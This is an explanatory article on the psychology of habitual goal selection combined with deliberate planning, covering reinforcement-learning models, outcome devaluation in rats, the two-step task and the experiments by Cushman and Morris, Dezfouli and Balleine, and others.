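# Habitual selection of goals combined with deliberate planning of means

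## Habit, planning and the choice of a goal

Habitual goal selection is a proposal from psychology that people choose a goal out of habit, because pursuing it has been rewarding before, and then plan the actions that will reach it. The two steps are usually hard to tell apart unless a person's surroundings change. For example, a woman who goes to the gym after work every weekday might spend a week in a city she does not know. At six o'clock she sets out to exercise, as she would at home, without considering a museum or an early dinner instead. Her usual route is useless here, so she searches for gyms nearby, finds out which ones sell a day pass, and decides whether to walk or take the tram.

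Health psychologists draw a related distinction between the habit of deciding to exercise and the habit of doing the exercise, which Gardner, Lally and Labudek, in *Introducing the Habit Theory and Application Special Interest Group*, credit to Phillips and Gardner (2016). Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia, six times a day for a week, what they were doing and how far habit had started it and was carrying it through. By these reports, habit had started 65% of behaviours and was carrying out 88%. Compared with other kinds of action, exercise was more often started by habit and less often carried out by it. These are self-reports, and starting a workout by habit is not the same as choosing a goal by its past rewards, but the findings make the traveller a believable case.

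A goal is a state of the world or a rule that an agent selects and then directs its actions toward, such as being in a gym by seven or eating no sugar on weekdays. Planning is choosing actions by predicting their results using an internal model of the world, such as a remembered map or an understanding of how day passes work. Psychologists disagree about what a habit consists of, but they broadly agree on how to recognise one. A habitual action continues for a while after its result has stopped being worth having.

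### The rat and the lever

Outcome devaluation tests for that mark of habit. The experimenter makes an outcome worthless and then checks whether the animal still acts to get it. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, describe a classic study by Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then removed the lever and paired the food with illness. When the lever was returned, rats with moderate training did not press it, while rats with extensive training kept pressing.

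Because no rat had fallen ill from pressing the lever, a rat that holds back must have combined two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings food and that the food is now bad. A rat that presses needs only some trace of its earlier pressing. Maskara and Tarraf Varella describe a gentler version in *The false duality of habitual versus goal-directed behavior*, in which the experimenter lets the rat eat its fill, and moderately and extensively trained rats differ in the same way.

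Evidence for habit in the strict sense, meaning insensitivity to devaluation, is thinner for people than for rats. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, count a single laboratory study in which long training made people insensitive to devaluation, and two larger attempts to replicate it failed. One reason is that participants notice the devaluation and start to think, and another is that an hour or two of button-pressing builds only a weak habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2024) did find the effect, which grew with longer training, using a procedure free of the usual laboratory constraints. Much of the work on people has relied on a different kind of test.

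### Looking up a value and working one out

That other test comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from reward. The theory gives an exact account of how the two groups of rats might differ.

In model-free control, the agent chooses by cached values. A cached value is a stored average of past reward, which the agent looks up at the moment of choice and does not recompute. After each action the average moves a little toward what just happened:

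Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the cached value of the action, r is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts Q. With Q = 0.5 and α = 0.2, a reward of 1 gives 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and no reward gives 0.5 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.4. The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error. When one action leads to another, the version in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* adds the cached value of the next action to r, so that a reward at the end of a sequence can also raise the cached values of the actions that began it.

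The formula contains no information about which actions lead to which outcomes. A model-free rat therefore keeps pressing the lever after the illness training, because its Q value for pressing changes only when a press has a disappointing result, and it made no presses during that training.

Model-based control, the technical term for planning, uses no such stored average. To value an action, a planner multiplies the value of each state the action might lead to by the probability of reaching it, then adds up the results. It does this for every available action and picks the one with the highest total. If the food loses its value, the next calculation lowers the value of every action that leads to food, including actions the animal has not tried since. These calculations take time and effort. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement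 Learning Systems*, describe the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between saving that time and effort and being flexible, because a cached value is quick to look up but slow to correct.

### The two-step task

A devaluation test is run only once. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that poses a similar problem repeatedly, and this task has become the standard way to distinguish the two kinds of control in people.

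Seventeen adults each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two Tibetan characters, whose meaning was irrelevant to the task. One character led to a screen of one colour 70% of the time and another colour 30% of the time; the other character had the reverse odds. On the coloured screen, participants chose between two more options and either won money or did not. Participants knew that the 70/30 odds were fixed, but were not told which character went with which colour. Each of the four final options had its own probability of winning, which drifted in small random steps between 25% and 75%, so participants always had more to learn.

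Later versions have a cover story that makes the logic easier to follow. Spaceship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet otherwise, while spaceship B does the reverse. Each planet has two aliens who may give treasure. Suppose the better alien on red gives treasure 60% of the time and the better alien on blue 40%. A planner values ship A at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and ship B at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46, so it takes A. This time the ship makes the rare trip to blue, and the better alien there gives treasure. With a learning rate of one half, the estimate for that alien rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The planner now values A at 0.63 and B at 0.67, so it switches to B, the ship that usually goes to blue. A simple model-free controller would instead favor A more strongly, because it raises the cached value of A when taking that ship leads to treasure.

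The other combinations follow by the same reasoning.

| Last trial | Model-free control | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | More likely to repeat the first choice | More likely to repeat it |
| Common transition, no reward | Less likely to repeat it | Less likely to repeat it |
| Rare transition, reward | More likely to repeat it | Less likely to repeat it |
| Rare transition, no reward | Less likely to repeat it | More likely to repeat it |

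The two controllers lead to the same choice after a common transition, so only rare transitions distinguish them. If only reward affects whether people repeat their choice, their behavior matches the model-free column, but if a rare transition reverses the effect of reward, they are planning.

Participants used both model-free learning and planning. Reward made them more likely to repeat their choice overall, but its effect also depended on the kind of transition. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two sets of values, the median participant weighted model-free values at 61% and planned values at 39%. Individuals varied a good deal, with 14 of the 17 showing a clear effect of reward, 10 showing the signature of planning, and only 7 showing both. The brain scans made it harder to treat the two systems as separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated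 with purely model-free prediction errors, reflected both kinds of value in proportions that matched people's choices.

Kool and colleagues report that among 197 people who did the task, those who planned more did not earn reliably more (the correlation was 0.10). The 39% therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of good sense. The choice of ship matters too little, and the estimates of the drifting rewards are too rough, for planning to raise earnings reliably. The task does show that planning takes mental resources. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Otto and others in which participants had to hold two numbers in mind during some trials. On those trials, the signature of planning almost disappeared, while the model-free signature remained.

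### Does a habit store a value?

Participants in the study by Daw and colleagues also tended to repeat their previous first choice, whether or not it had been rewarded. The usual analysis accounts for this with a constant term. Some psychologists, though, think such a tendency is closer to what "habit" should mean than anything classed as model-free.

*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, a review article in social psychology, treats a habit as an association in memory between a context and a response, which the context sets off directly, whatever the person's goals. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig gave the idea a computational form, using a simulation to argue that habits can grow from repetition without reward. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Shenhav's summary was that doing something leads a person to do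 it more. Unlike a cached value, the strength of such a habit, H, can be updated without regard to reward. Each time the agent takes the action, H ← H + α(1 − H), and each time it does something else in the same situation, H shrinks toward zero. From H = 0.5 with α = 0.2, one repetition gives 0.6, whether or not the action is rewarded.

"Habit" can mean either choice by cached value or repetition strength, which involves no value. Adams's version of the devaluation test cannot distinguish the two, because both predict that an overtrained rat will go back to the lever. Their predictions differ if presses then bring bad food. The cached value falls with each press, so the pressing should fade. Repetition strength rises with each press and weakens only when something else, such as a plan or an obstacle, gets the animal to act differently. The predictions also differ when two options have been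 equally rewarding but the agent has chosen one far more often. Cached values would make the agent indifferent, whereas repetition strength would favour the familiar option.

Nebe and colleagues tested that last case. Over five days, participants learned how many points each of eight shapes was worth. Two shapes might both be worth 5 points, but one appeared mostly beside a 3-point shape, so people kept choosing it, and the other mostly beside a 7-point shape, so they kept passing it over. The screen showed the points for both shapes after every choice, so participants had ample chance to learn the values of the neglected shapes too. The two equal shapes appeared together only at the end. In a second task, the researchers gave no rewards and told participants which figure to pick. They found that more frequent choice in training produced stronger habit at test, and concluded that habits may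 arise without external reward. However, habit from frequency was only weakly related to the value-based measures of habit, the laboratory measures did not overlap, and none of them corresponded to the habits people reported in daily life.

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) asked whether cached values are needed at all to explain how people learn from reward in simple tasks. Collins reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people who had learned which of three keys went with each picture. When there were few pictures to remember, people avoided keys that had already proved wrong. With six pictures, they seemed to learn little from their errors in most of the datasets that included that many. The best-fitting model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever choice the person had just made, right or wrong.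 The slow process learns nothing useful by itself, but working memory steers enough choices toward the right key for repetition to strengthen the correct responses, and the resulting behaviour looks like learning from reward. Collins does not rule out that value learning runs alongside these processes and would show up in other tasks.

Evidence from the brains of mice offers some support for this. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right according to a sound and measured dopamine at the tail of the striatum. The signal was large when a movement was unexpected given the sound, shrank as the pairing became familiar, and did not respond to the size of the reward. Stimulating it when the mice chose made them more likely to repeat that choice on later trials. In simulations,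 a controller with only this signal never learned the task, because it kept repeating its random choices. It became useful once a reward-driven controller had begun to choose well. Collins's model divides the labour in much the same way, except that working memory, rather than reward learning, finds the good choices that repetition then preserves.

The dispute over whether habits depend on cached value or repetition also applies to goals. If the traveller sets out to exercise because exercise has a high cached value, a series of miserable workouts should make her less likely to choose that goal. If repetition alone brings the goal to mind, her habit could survive the miserable workouts, and she would have to spend a month of evenings on something else to weaken it.

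The two-step task, as Daw and colleagues ran it, was not designed to settle whether she chooses goals by habit, in either sense, or by planning. Participants did not have to come up with a goal, because the experiment gave them money to win and a handful of states to pass through on the way. Outside the laboratory, as Kool and colleagues point out, the number of goals a person might adopt at any moment is enormous, and a planner would have to work out what each would bring before ranking them. Theorists have combined habit and planning in opposite ways. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) have the planner choose among single actions and habitual sequences of actions, whereas Cushman and Morris (2015) proposed that people select a goal using cached values and then plan how to reach it.

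## The experiment in which reward attached to a goal

People need a goal before they can plan how to reach it. In *The Paradox of Automatic Planning*, a talk given two years before the proposal appeared in print, Cushman (2013) asked where people's goals come from and how they can choose one without too much computation. Kool and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a person who considers every possible goal in alphabetical order, starting with running off with an aardvark and then with an abacus, and who would never reach a sensible goal.

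Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that people choose a goal without first planning for each one. A person stores a value for each goal they have pursued in a given kind of situation, uses those values to pick a goal, and then plans only for that goal. Suppose that 50 goals are available, and that working out how to reach one and what it would bring takes 1,000 steps of mental simulation. Planning for every goal would take 50,000 steps, while picking one by its stored value and then planning for it would take 50 lookups and 1,000 steps.

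Their example is a journalist who covers a different event each day. The goals hardly vary: find out what has happened that morning, consult the editor, obtain interviews, write a draft. The means vary widely, since getting an interview with the president takes different steps from getting one with a political dissident. Caching therefore works well for the journalist's goals but badly for the actions that reach them. A cached value for the goal "obtain interviews" stays useful from one day to the next, but one for the action "ring the press office" would be worthless when the journalist needs to interview the dissident.

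### A stored value for each goal

The formal version needs only a small change to ordinary model-free learning. The cached value now belongs to a goal g in a kind of situation s, and the agent updates it whenever reward r follows the pursuit of that goal:

Q(s,g) ← Q(s,g) + α(r − Q(s,g))

The agent then chooses among goals with a softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(g | s) = exp(βQ(s,g)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,g′))

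The sum runs over all the goals g′ available in that situation. β sets how strongly the choice of goal depends on value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at a very high β it nearly always picks the goal with the highest value. Once it has a goal, the agent uses its model of the world to find the action a that maximizes P(g | s, a), the chance of reaching g. Reward plays no part in this last step, so the agent can plan how to get to the dissident without knowing whether the interview is worth having.

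Because the values depend on the situation, the journalist's goals can come in a sensible order without anyone planning the whole day. Before any interviews, "obtain interviews" might have a value of 0.8 and "write a draft" 0.3. Once the notebook is full, the values might be reversed. The early goals bring no reward themselves, but they can still gain value under the version of the learning rule that adds the cached value of the next choice to r. Finding out the morning's news leads to a situation in which interviewing has a high value, and some of that value passes back to the goal of finding out the news.

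### What the shortcut costs

The stored values of goals, like those of lever presses, are slow to correct. Suppose "obtain interviews" has a value of 0.9 and "read the documents" 0.5, and a new owner then stops printing quotations, so that interviews bring no reward. With α = 0.2, the value of interviewing falls to 0.72 after one unrewarded interview, 0.58 after two and 0.46 after three, when it first drops below the value of reading the documents. With α = 0.05, this takes twelve interviews. A journalist who also used planning to choose goals would switch on hearing of the new policy.

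Planning the means does not shorten this delay, and arguably makes the waste harder to spot. The journalist still finds the right intermediary, books the train, and comes back with an interview. Someone watching would see intelligent, flexible behaviour and might well assume that the journalist had chosen the goal just as intelligently.

Goals that the agent has never tried have no record of reward, so an agent that chooses strictly by cached value has no reason to prefer a new goal, however good it would be. Softmax choice helps a little because it sometimes picks a goal with a low value, but with thousands of possible goals, a random pick is unlikely to be a good one.

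The learning rule credits whichever goal the agent was pursuing when the reward came, even if the reward had nothing to do with that goal. A journalist who sets out for an interview, doesn't get it, but finds a better story at the railway station will value interviews more afterwards. Cushman and Morris built their experiment around this kind of mistake.

### Four actions and three colours

The experiment needed a reward that would change the next choice of someone who stores values for goals, but not that of a planner. The standard two-step task does not provide one, because its rare transitions lead to the place where the other option usually goes, and a planner has good reason to respond to a reward there.

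In the modified task described by Kool and colleagues, participants choose on each trial between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. All four lead to a green state with the same low probability. A participant who picks action 1 over action 2 therefore shows that they are aiming for blue. On the critical trials, the chosen action leads to green instead, which either gives a reward or does not. The next trial offers a different pair of actions.

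For example, a participant with α = 0.2 might start with blue and red both valued at 0.5, choose action 1, land on green and win. If the participant selects goals by habit and was pursuing blue, the reward raises blue's value to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, although blue never appeared. The participant then chooses between actions 3 and 4. With β = 5, the chance of choosing blue is 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.1)), or 0.62, and the planner carries out that choice by taking action 3. If green had brought no reward, blue's value would have fallen to 0.4 and the chance of action 3 to 0.38.

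A planner with an accurate model assigns a higher value to green after the reward. Suppose green comes up on one trial in five and its value has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. Action 3 is now worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, and action 4 is worth the same because it leads to green just as often, so the planner chooses action 3 with probability 0.50. A learner that caches action values also chooses action 3 with probability 0.50, but because the value it has raised is that of action 1, which is not on offer.

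| Learner | Action 3 over 4, after green pays | Action 3 over 4, after green pays nothing | Action 1 over 2, after green pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual goal selection | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Accurate planning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cached values for actions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

As the last column shows, the next trial has to offer new actions, because if action 1 were offered again, an ordinary habit of action would look just like a habit of goal selection. Ordinary trials can't distinguish a habit of goal selection from accurate planning, because when action 1 leads to blue and blue is rewarded, an accurate planner also revalues blue and takes action 3 over action 4 with probability 0.60.

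Nor can a blend of planning and action habits produce the effect. In the usual hybrid model, as Kool (2017) writes it, the two sets of values combine as

Q_net = w × Q_planned + (1 − w) × Q_cached

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on planning. For actions 3 and 4 the planned values are equal and the cached values are equal, so the net values are equal whatever w is. The hybrid model has two controllers valuing the same actions side by side. Cushman and Morris put one controller above the other, and only that arrangement predicts a preference here.

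The prediction depends on how finely people divide up situations. If a participant treated "choosing between 1 and 2" and "choosing between 3 and 4" as different situations, each would have its own stored value for blue, and a reward in one would not carry over to the other. A null result would therefore have been hard to interpret, but the effect appeared, which means that people treated the two choices as occasions for the same goal.

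### What participants did

Kool and colleagues report that participants across several experiments showed exactly the predicted effect. When an action that usually leads to blue led to green instead, the reward in green influenced whether participants went on to choose the other blue action. The chapter gives the direction of the effect but not its size or the number of people tested, so the 0.62 in the worked example is an illustration, not an estimate. Cushman and Morris add that people chose this way spontaneously.

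That is a little surprising, because the task gave them hardly any reason to. The argument for caching goals is that there are too many to plan for, but here there were only two. Planning for both would have taken very little effort, and the shortcut had no offsetting benefit, since a win on green carries no information about blue. If red is slightly better, a lucky win on green can push a participant toward the worse colour. The most natural reading is that people credit their goals by default, without first checking whether the situation calls for it.

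The result also bears on the dispute over whether habits store values or simply grow with repetition. If choosing blue strengthened a value-free tendency to choose it again, blue's strength might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and red's fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The same softmax rule would then give action 3 a probability of 0.73, whether or not green had produced a reward. Participants responded to the reward, which repetition alone cannot explain. Repetition may also have had an effect, and it may matter more over months or years than in a single session.

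"Habit" may not be a good word for an effect that appears after one reward. A participant could produce the same result by consciously following a rule such as "I went for blue and won, so I'll go for blue again." That would mean misinterpreting the win, but it would require only a memory of the last trial and no stored average. In Collins's reanalysis of simpler tasks, working memory of this kind explains a good deal of apparent reward learning. The two accounts make different predictions over several trials. With α = 0.2, a reward that raised the value of blue by 0.1 still contributes 0.08 after the next time the participant goes for blue and 0.064 after the time after that, whereas under a rule about the last trial, the reward affects only the next choice. The predictions should also differ when participants have to hold numbers in mind, as in the experiment by Otto and others, because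 that load ought to interfere with a remembered rule much more than with a cached value.

### A later task that cannot separate the two

Kool and colleagues later used a two-step task without rare transitions, in which a habit of goal selection could easily be mistaken for planning. Each trial begins on one of two starting screens, each with its own pair of options. Each option always leads to the same one of two second screens, where the participant receives a reward between 0 and 9. A learner that caches values for actions keeps separate records for the two starting screens, so a reward earned from one does not affect its choices on the other. A planner knows that both screens lead to the same two places and uses what it learned from one when choosing on the other. The researchers therefore treat this transfer as a sign of planning.

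After aiming for one of the second screens and doing well there, someone who caches values for goals would also be more likely to aim for it again from either start. The task has no green state to send people somewhere they were not heading, so the goal a participant chose and the state that gave the reward are always the same, and the task cannot show which of them received the credit. Its main result was that, among 184 people, those who scored higher on planning earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of what the measure counts as planning may be habitual goal selection, which would often lead to the same choices on this task.

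In a further experiment with this task, a cue at the start of some trials told participants that rewards would be worth five times as much, and their choices on those trials showed more signs of planning. The same increase had no effect in the original two-step task, where planning does not raise earnings. Kool and colleagues conclude that people weigh the gains from planning against the effort it takes. They predict that higher stakes would also make people rely less on habitual goal selection in Cushman and Morris's task, and they wonder whether people who find planning more effortful select goals by habit more often. A test of either idea would need something like the green trials, because the newer task does not distinguish the two processes.

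### Planners who misunderstand the task

All of this assumes that the planner in the worked example knows how the task works. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that many participants in such experiments do not. They gave people more detailed instructions for a task like the standard one and found that choices became mainly model-based, with little if any sign of simple model-free control. Their 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, describes the instructions as stories that gave a reason for the rare transitions. In one version, 21 participants read a story about magic carpets, and in the other, 24 read one about spaceships.

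These groups are small, though no smaller than the one Daw and colleagues tested. The more damaging part of the argument is that planning from a false belief can look model-free. A participant might wrongly believe that the choice of spaceship affects how generous the aliens are. If the ship makes its rare trip and an alien gives treasure, the participant gives the ship some of the credit and takes it again. An analyst would count that choice as model-free, although the participant planned it carefully. Hare and Feher da Silva showed that pure planners with inaccurate models can produce the mixed pattern that researchers had taken as evidence of two systems.

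The same objection applies to the green trials, but it requires a particular mistake. A planner prefers action 3 after a win on green only if it believes that the blue actions lead to green more often than the red actions do. Suppose a participant puts the chance at 0.4 for actions 1 and 3, and 0.1 for actions 2 and 4. After the win, action 3 is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54 and action 4 is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51. With β = 5, the participant picks action 3 with probability 0.54. If green gives no reward, the probability is 0.46. Habitual goal selection predicts a difference in the same direction, but this planner has no cached values for goals.

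A participant could plausibly believe this. They have just chosen a blue action and seen green. If they estimate the odds from recent experience and think of actions 1 and 3 together as "the blue ones", they will for a while expect green to follow blue actions more often.

Such a belief has a fairly weak effect. The gap it produces between the two actions is the gap under habitual goal selection multiplied by the difference in the believed chances, here 0.3. To reach 0.62 with the same α and β, a participant would have to believe that blue actions always lead to green and red actions never do. But the size of the effect does not reliably show which process a person uses, because β differs from person to person, and a planner with β near 17 would reach 0.62 with the milder belief. This planner would respond twice as strongly to a win on blue as to a win on green, whereas a pure habitual goal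 selector would respond equally to both. A person who mixes accurate planning with habitual goal selection would show a similar imbalance, so comparing the two kinds of trial narrows the possibilities but does not leave only one.

Morris (2022) replies more directly in *Habits of thought*, a dissertation on habits in mental operations such as setting a goal. Morris reports that people kept setting a goal after being rewarded for doing so, even when they knew the reward was irrelevant to their present situation. The muddled planner responds to green because a win there seems to be worth something for the future. A person who knows that a win there has no future value has no reason to respond, whatever they believe about the odds. This is a good reply, but it relies on participants having understood that the reward was irrelevant, and Hare and Feher da Silva argue that experimenters overestimate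 what participants have understood.

There is also evidence that people who know little about a task do not simply plan with a wrong model. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified two-step task without explaining its structure. From the start, reward made them repeat their first choice, whichever kind of transition had preceded the reward. After 900 trials, only 10 showed clear signs of planning. The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the remaining 57. In the next 300 trials, 21 of those 41 planned, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation.

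These volunteers could hardly have been reasoning from a detailed but mistaken model in the first few trials. The simplest explanation is that reward strengthened the choice it followed. A sceptic can reply that "this button is lucky" is also a model, though a crude one. This disagreement is partly about words, because a planner whose whole model is that a button tends to bring reward will make much the same choices as a learner with a cached value for the button.

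For the green trials, though, better instructions should separate the two accounts. Participants who select goals habitually must know that actions 1 and 3 both lead to blue, or they could not plan how to get there, but they need not be wrong about green. An experimenter could give participants a story explaining why every action sometimes ends in green, and check that they understood it. The preference should then disappear if it came from muddled planning, but persist if it came from habitual goal selection.

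### Actions that seem alike

Another worry is that people may generalise a reward for one blue action to the other because the two are similar. Suppose a win after action 1 also updates action 3, at a fraction k of the usual rate. With k = 0.5, the value of action 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the participant chooses it over action 4 with probability 0.56. With k = 1, the probability is 0.62, the same as under habitual goal selection, even though the learner stores values only for actions.

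If the resemblance is in how the actions look, an experimenter can easily control for it by assigning the symbols at random for each participant, so that on average the blue actions look no more alike than any other two. But people may also group actions 1 and 3 because both lead to blue, and randomizing the symbols won't prevent that. They would then associate the reward with the category "blue actions".

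If action 1 becomes available again, partial generalisation predicts that a win on green will boost it more than action 3, while pure habitual goal selection predicts the same boost for both. A larger effect on action 1 would not refute Cushman and Morris, since people may have habits of both action and goal selection. An equal effect would count against all but the most complete generalisation.

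Complete spreading of value from one action to another can be distinguished from goal selection only when the means change. Suppose that, after a win following action 1, the experimenter announces that actions 3 and 4 have swapped destinations. Someone who has attached value to blue will now take action 4 without trying it first, while someone whose stored value has spread from action 1 to action 3 will still take action 3. Another test would be to add a fifth action and tell participants that it leads to blue. In the journalist example the means do change, since interviewing the dissident requires steps that interviewing the president did not, and the journalist still pursues the interview. Destinations are fixed in the four-action task, so the green trials alone give weaker evidence for flexible planning of means than for habitual selection of goals.

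### When does the goal get its credit?

In Cushman and Morris's account, the participant aims for blue, receives a reward, and that goal gains value. But a participant could also press action 1 with no particular goal, get a reward from green, and only then think of action 1 as the one that normally leads to blue. The participant would then credit the reward to blue by inference.

People use their knowledge of a task in this way. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* reports an experiment in which participants chose a pair of lotteries, knowing that only one of the two would be played, and could work out afterwards which one it had been. Model-free credit went preferentially to the lottery they inferred had been played. A model of the task can therefore affect which cached value a reward updates, even though the value is a simple average of past reward.

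On this account blue still gains value, and participants still plan to reach it through action 3. But the account drops the proposal's central claim, that participants had selected blue as a goal when they acted. Forced choices could separate the two readings. If the computer picks action 1 and the participant merely carries it out, there is no selection of blue to reinforce, so a win on green should not make action 3 more likely on the next trial. If the effect instead comes from inference after the fact, the win should make action 3 more likely just as before, because the participant still knows where action 1 usually leads.

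## Two other ways of combining habit and planning

People could also do the reverse of what Cushman and Morris described, planning which goal to pursue and then reaching it by habit. Dezfouli and Balleine give the example of someone who compares a restaurant on her side of the road with one on the far side and decides to cross. She then walks to the crossing point, looks left and steps out without deciding on any of these actions, and starts making decisions again when she gets the menu.

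### Habits as sequences of actions

In psychology, a chunk is a series of actions that a person stores and starts as a single unit. *Repetition costs in sequence chunking* describes how learner drivers first press the clutch and shift the gear as separate acts, then with practice combine them into one fluid motion. A chunk runs open-loop, meaning that the person performs each action without checking what the previous one achieved. Dezfouli and Balleine treat habits as chunks of this kind. A planner can choose or refuse the whole chunk according to what it usually leads to, but does not evaluate the steps inside it.

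Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, use this idea to explain why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food that has become worthless. They argue that long training joins the press and the actions around it, such as approaching the lever and going to the food tray, into a single unit. The rat then no longer evaluates the outcome of the press, because that outcome falls inside the unit. They cite work by Ostlund and colleagues in which devaluing the food had less effect on presses immediately followed by a visit to the tray than on single presses. In an earlier experiment, rats learned two sequences of responses, each for a different food. Devaluing one food made the rats perform its sequence less often, although the individual responses within the sequence seemed unaffected.

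The explanation depends on where a chunk begins and ends, which nobody can observe directly. A visit to the tray also ends in food, so a rat might be expected to give up the press-and-visit chunk readily when the food loses its value. Balleine and Dezfouli can reply that the chunk extends past the tray, but the theory is hard to test if the boundary can be moved to fit the result. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* raises the related difficulty that nothing marks the start or end of a trial when animals can respond whenever they like. A task with separate trials and a fixed number of choices tests the idea more fairly.

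### The second key press

Dezfouli and Balleine had 15 people complete 270 trials of a modified two-step task. Participants first pressed one of two keys, each of which brought up one slot machine 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, as usual in this task. They then pressed one of the same keys to play the machine, which paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2. In the version by Daw and colleagues, the symbols moved from side to side, so no fixed pair of movements could become a habit. In the modified task, "left, then right" was the same pair of movements every time, so it could become one.

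The first key presses showed the usual mixture of planning and apparently model-free choice, but Dezfouli and Balleine argue that the apparently model-free choices can be explained without cached values. Suppose a participant presses left, gets the machine that left rarely brings, then presses right and wins. A planner who treats "left-right" as a single option learns that this option brought money and repeats it, regardless of which machine appeared after the first press. An analyst who looked only at the first press would mistake this for model-free control.

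The second press can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a participant presses left again, but this time the other machine appears. They will still press right if they are repeating the sequence. If they are instead choosing each press by its cached value, they have separate values for each machine, so a win on one gives them no reason to press right on the other.

When the last trial had been rewarded and participants repeated their first press, they tended to repeat the second press too, even on a different machine. The estimate for this combined effect was 1.02, about 2.7 times its standard error. Reward by itself had no reliable effect on the second press, which counts against the idea that people generalised a win on the right key from one machine to the other. The tendency appeared only when the second press came within 437 milliseconds, roughly as expected if participants had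 already settled on it before they saw the machine. When the researchers compared two families of models, the family with planned sequences did better than the one with cached action values, with a probability of 0.99.

This is good evidence that people use sequences, though from a small sample, but weaker evidence that they use nothing else. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that cached action values could operate alongside the sequences, and that people might choose whole sequences by cached value. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with length. Two keys allow four sequences of two presses but 1,024 sequences of ten, so a planner outside the laboratory would need some way to decide which sequences to consider.

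### Sequences and cached values together

In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) tested whether people use cached values as well as action sequences. They realized that a planned sequence can look like model-free control only when all wins look alike. If every win ends on the same picture of money, a person who has just run a sequence automatically knows that "left-right" won, but not which route it took. So they gave each combination of second screen and key its own end screen, worth between −5 and 5 points, with values that drifted over time. A planner who reaches a valuable end screen by a rare route can then work out that the other first key usually leads there, and should switch to it.

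The 96 people in the first experiment showed the signs of planning, but they also tended to repeat their first press after a high reward, whatever route they had taken. Simulated planners that used sequences showed no such tendency. Participants also repeated their second press in the way Dezfouli and Balleine had found, and did so faster when completing a sequence. A sceptic could still argue that people acting automatically ignored the end screens.

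The second experiment, with 197 people, addressed that doubt. Each first key now led to the same red screen 20% of the time, and either key pressed there brought the same number of points. Points on red therefore gave an accurate planner no reason to prefer one first key over the other, as with the green state in the four-action task. If people chose whole sequences by cached value, or automatically credited them with whatever reward followed, points on red should have made them repeat the whole sequence. The researchers found no such effect after red, and their data were about 41 times more probable on the assumption of no effect. The sequence effect was strong after ordinary transitions. People therefore seem to choose sequences by planning, as Dezfouli and Balleine had supposed. However, each extra point on red raised the odds of repeating the first press by about 22%.

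Morris and Cushman conclude that people plan their choice of sequences while also using cached values for single actions. The second half of that conclusion is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. Every trial offered the same two first keys, and without new ones, like actions 3 and 4 in the earlier task, a cached value for the press can't be distinguished from a cached value for the goal. The experiment does show that planned sequences cannot account for all the influence of past reward.

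The muddled planners of the previous section could complicate the interpretation of these results too. Morris and Cushman excluded 84 people who said afterwards that they had not believed what they were told about the red screen, for example that both keys were equally likely to lead there. This removes the most obvious cases, but perhaps not all of them. The results of model fitting were less clear than the choices themselves. In the second experiment, model fitting strongly favoured planned sequences combined with partly cached single actions. In the first, the best-fitting model used cached values for sequences too, and a model with no sequences was a fairly close second.

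### Planning for a few steps

Habit and planning can also share the work of evaluating a single choice. Even the best supercomputers, as *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* points out, cannot follow every possible line of a chess game to its end. A practical solution is to look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people do something similar, which they call "plan until habit". A person simulates k steps and uses a cached value for everything beyond them:

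Q(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k Q_cached(s′,a′)

The r terms are the rewards the person foresees in the first k steps. The situation at the end of those steps is s′, and a′ is the action with the highest cached value there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. When an action can lead to several situations, the person averages their values, weighted by probability. When k = 0, the person uses only the cached value, and a large enough k gives pure planning.

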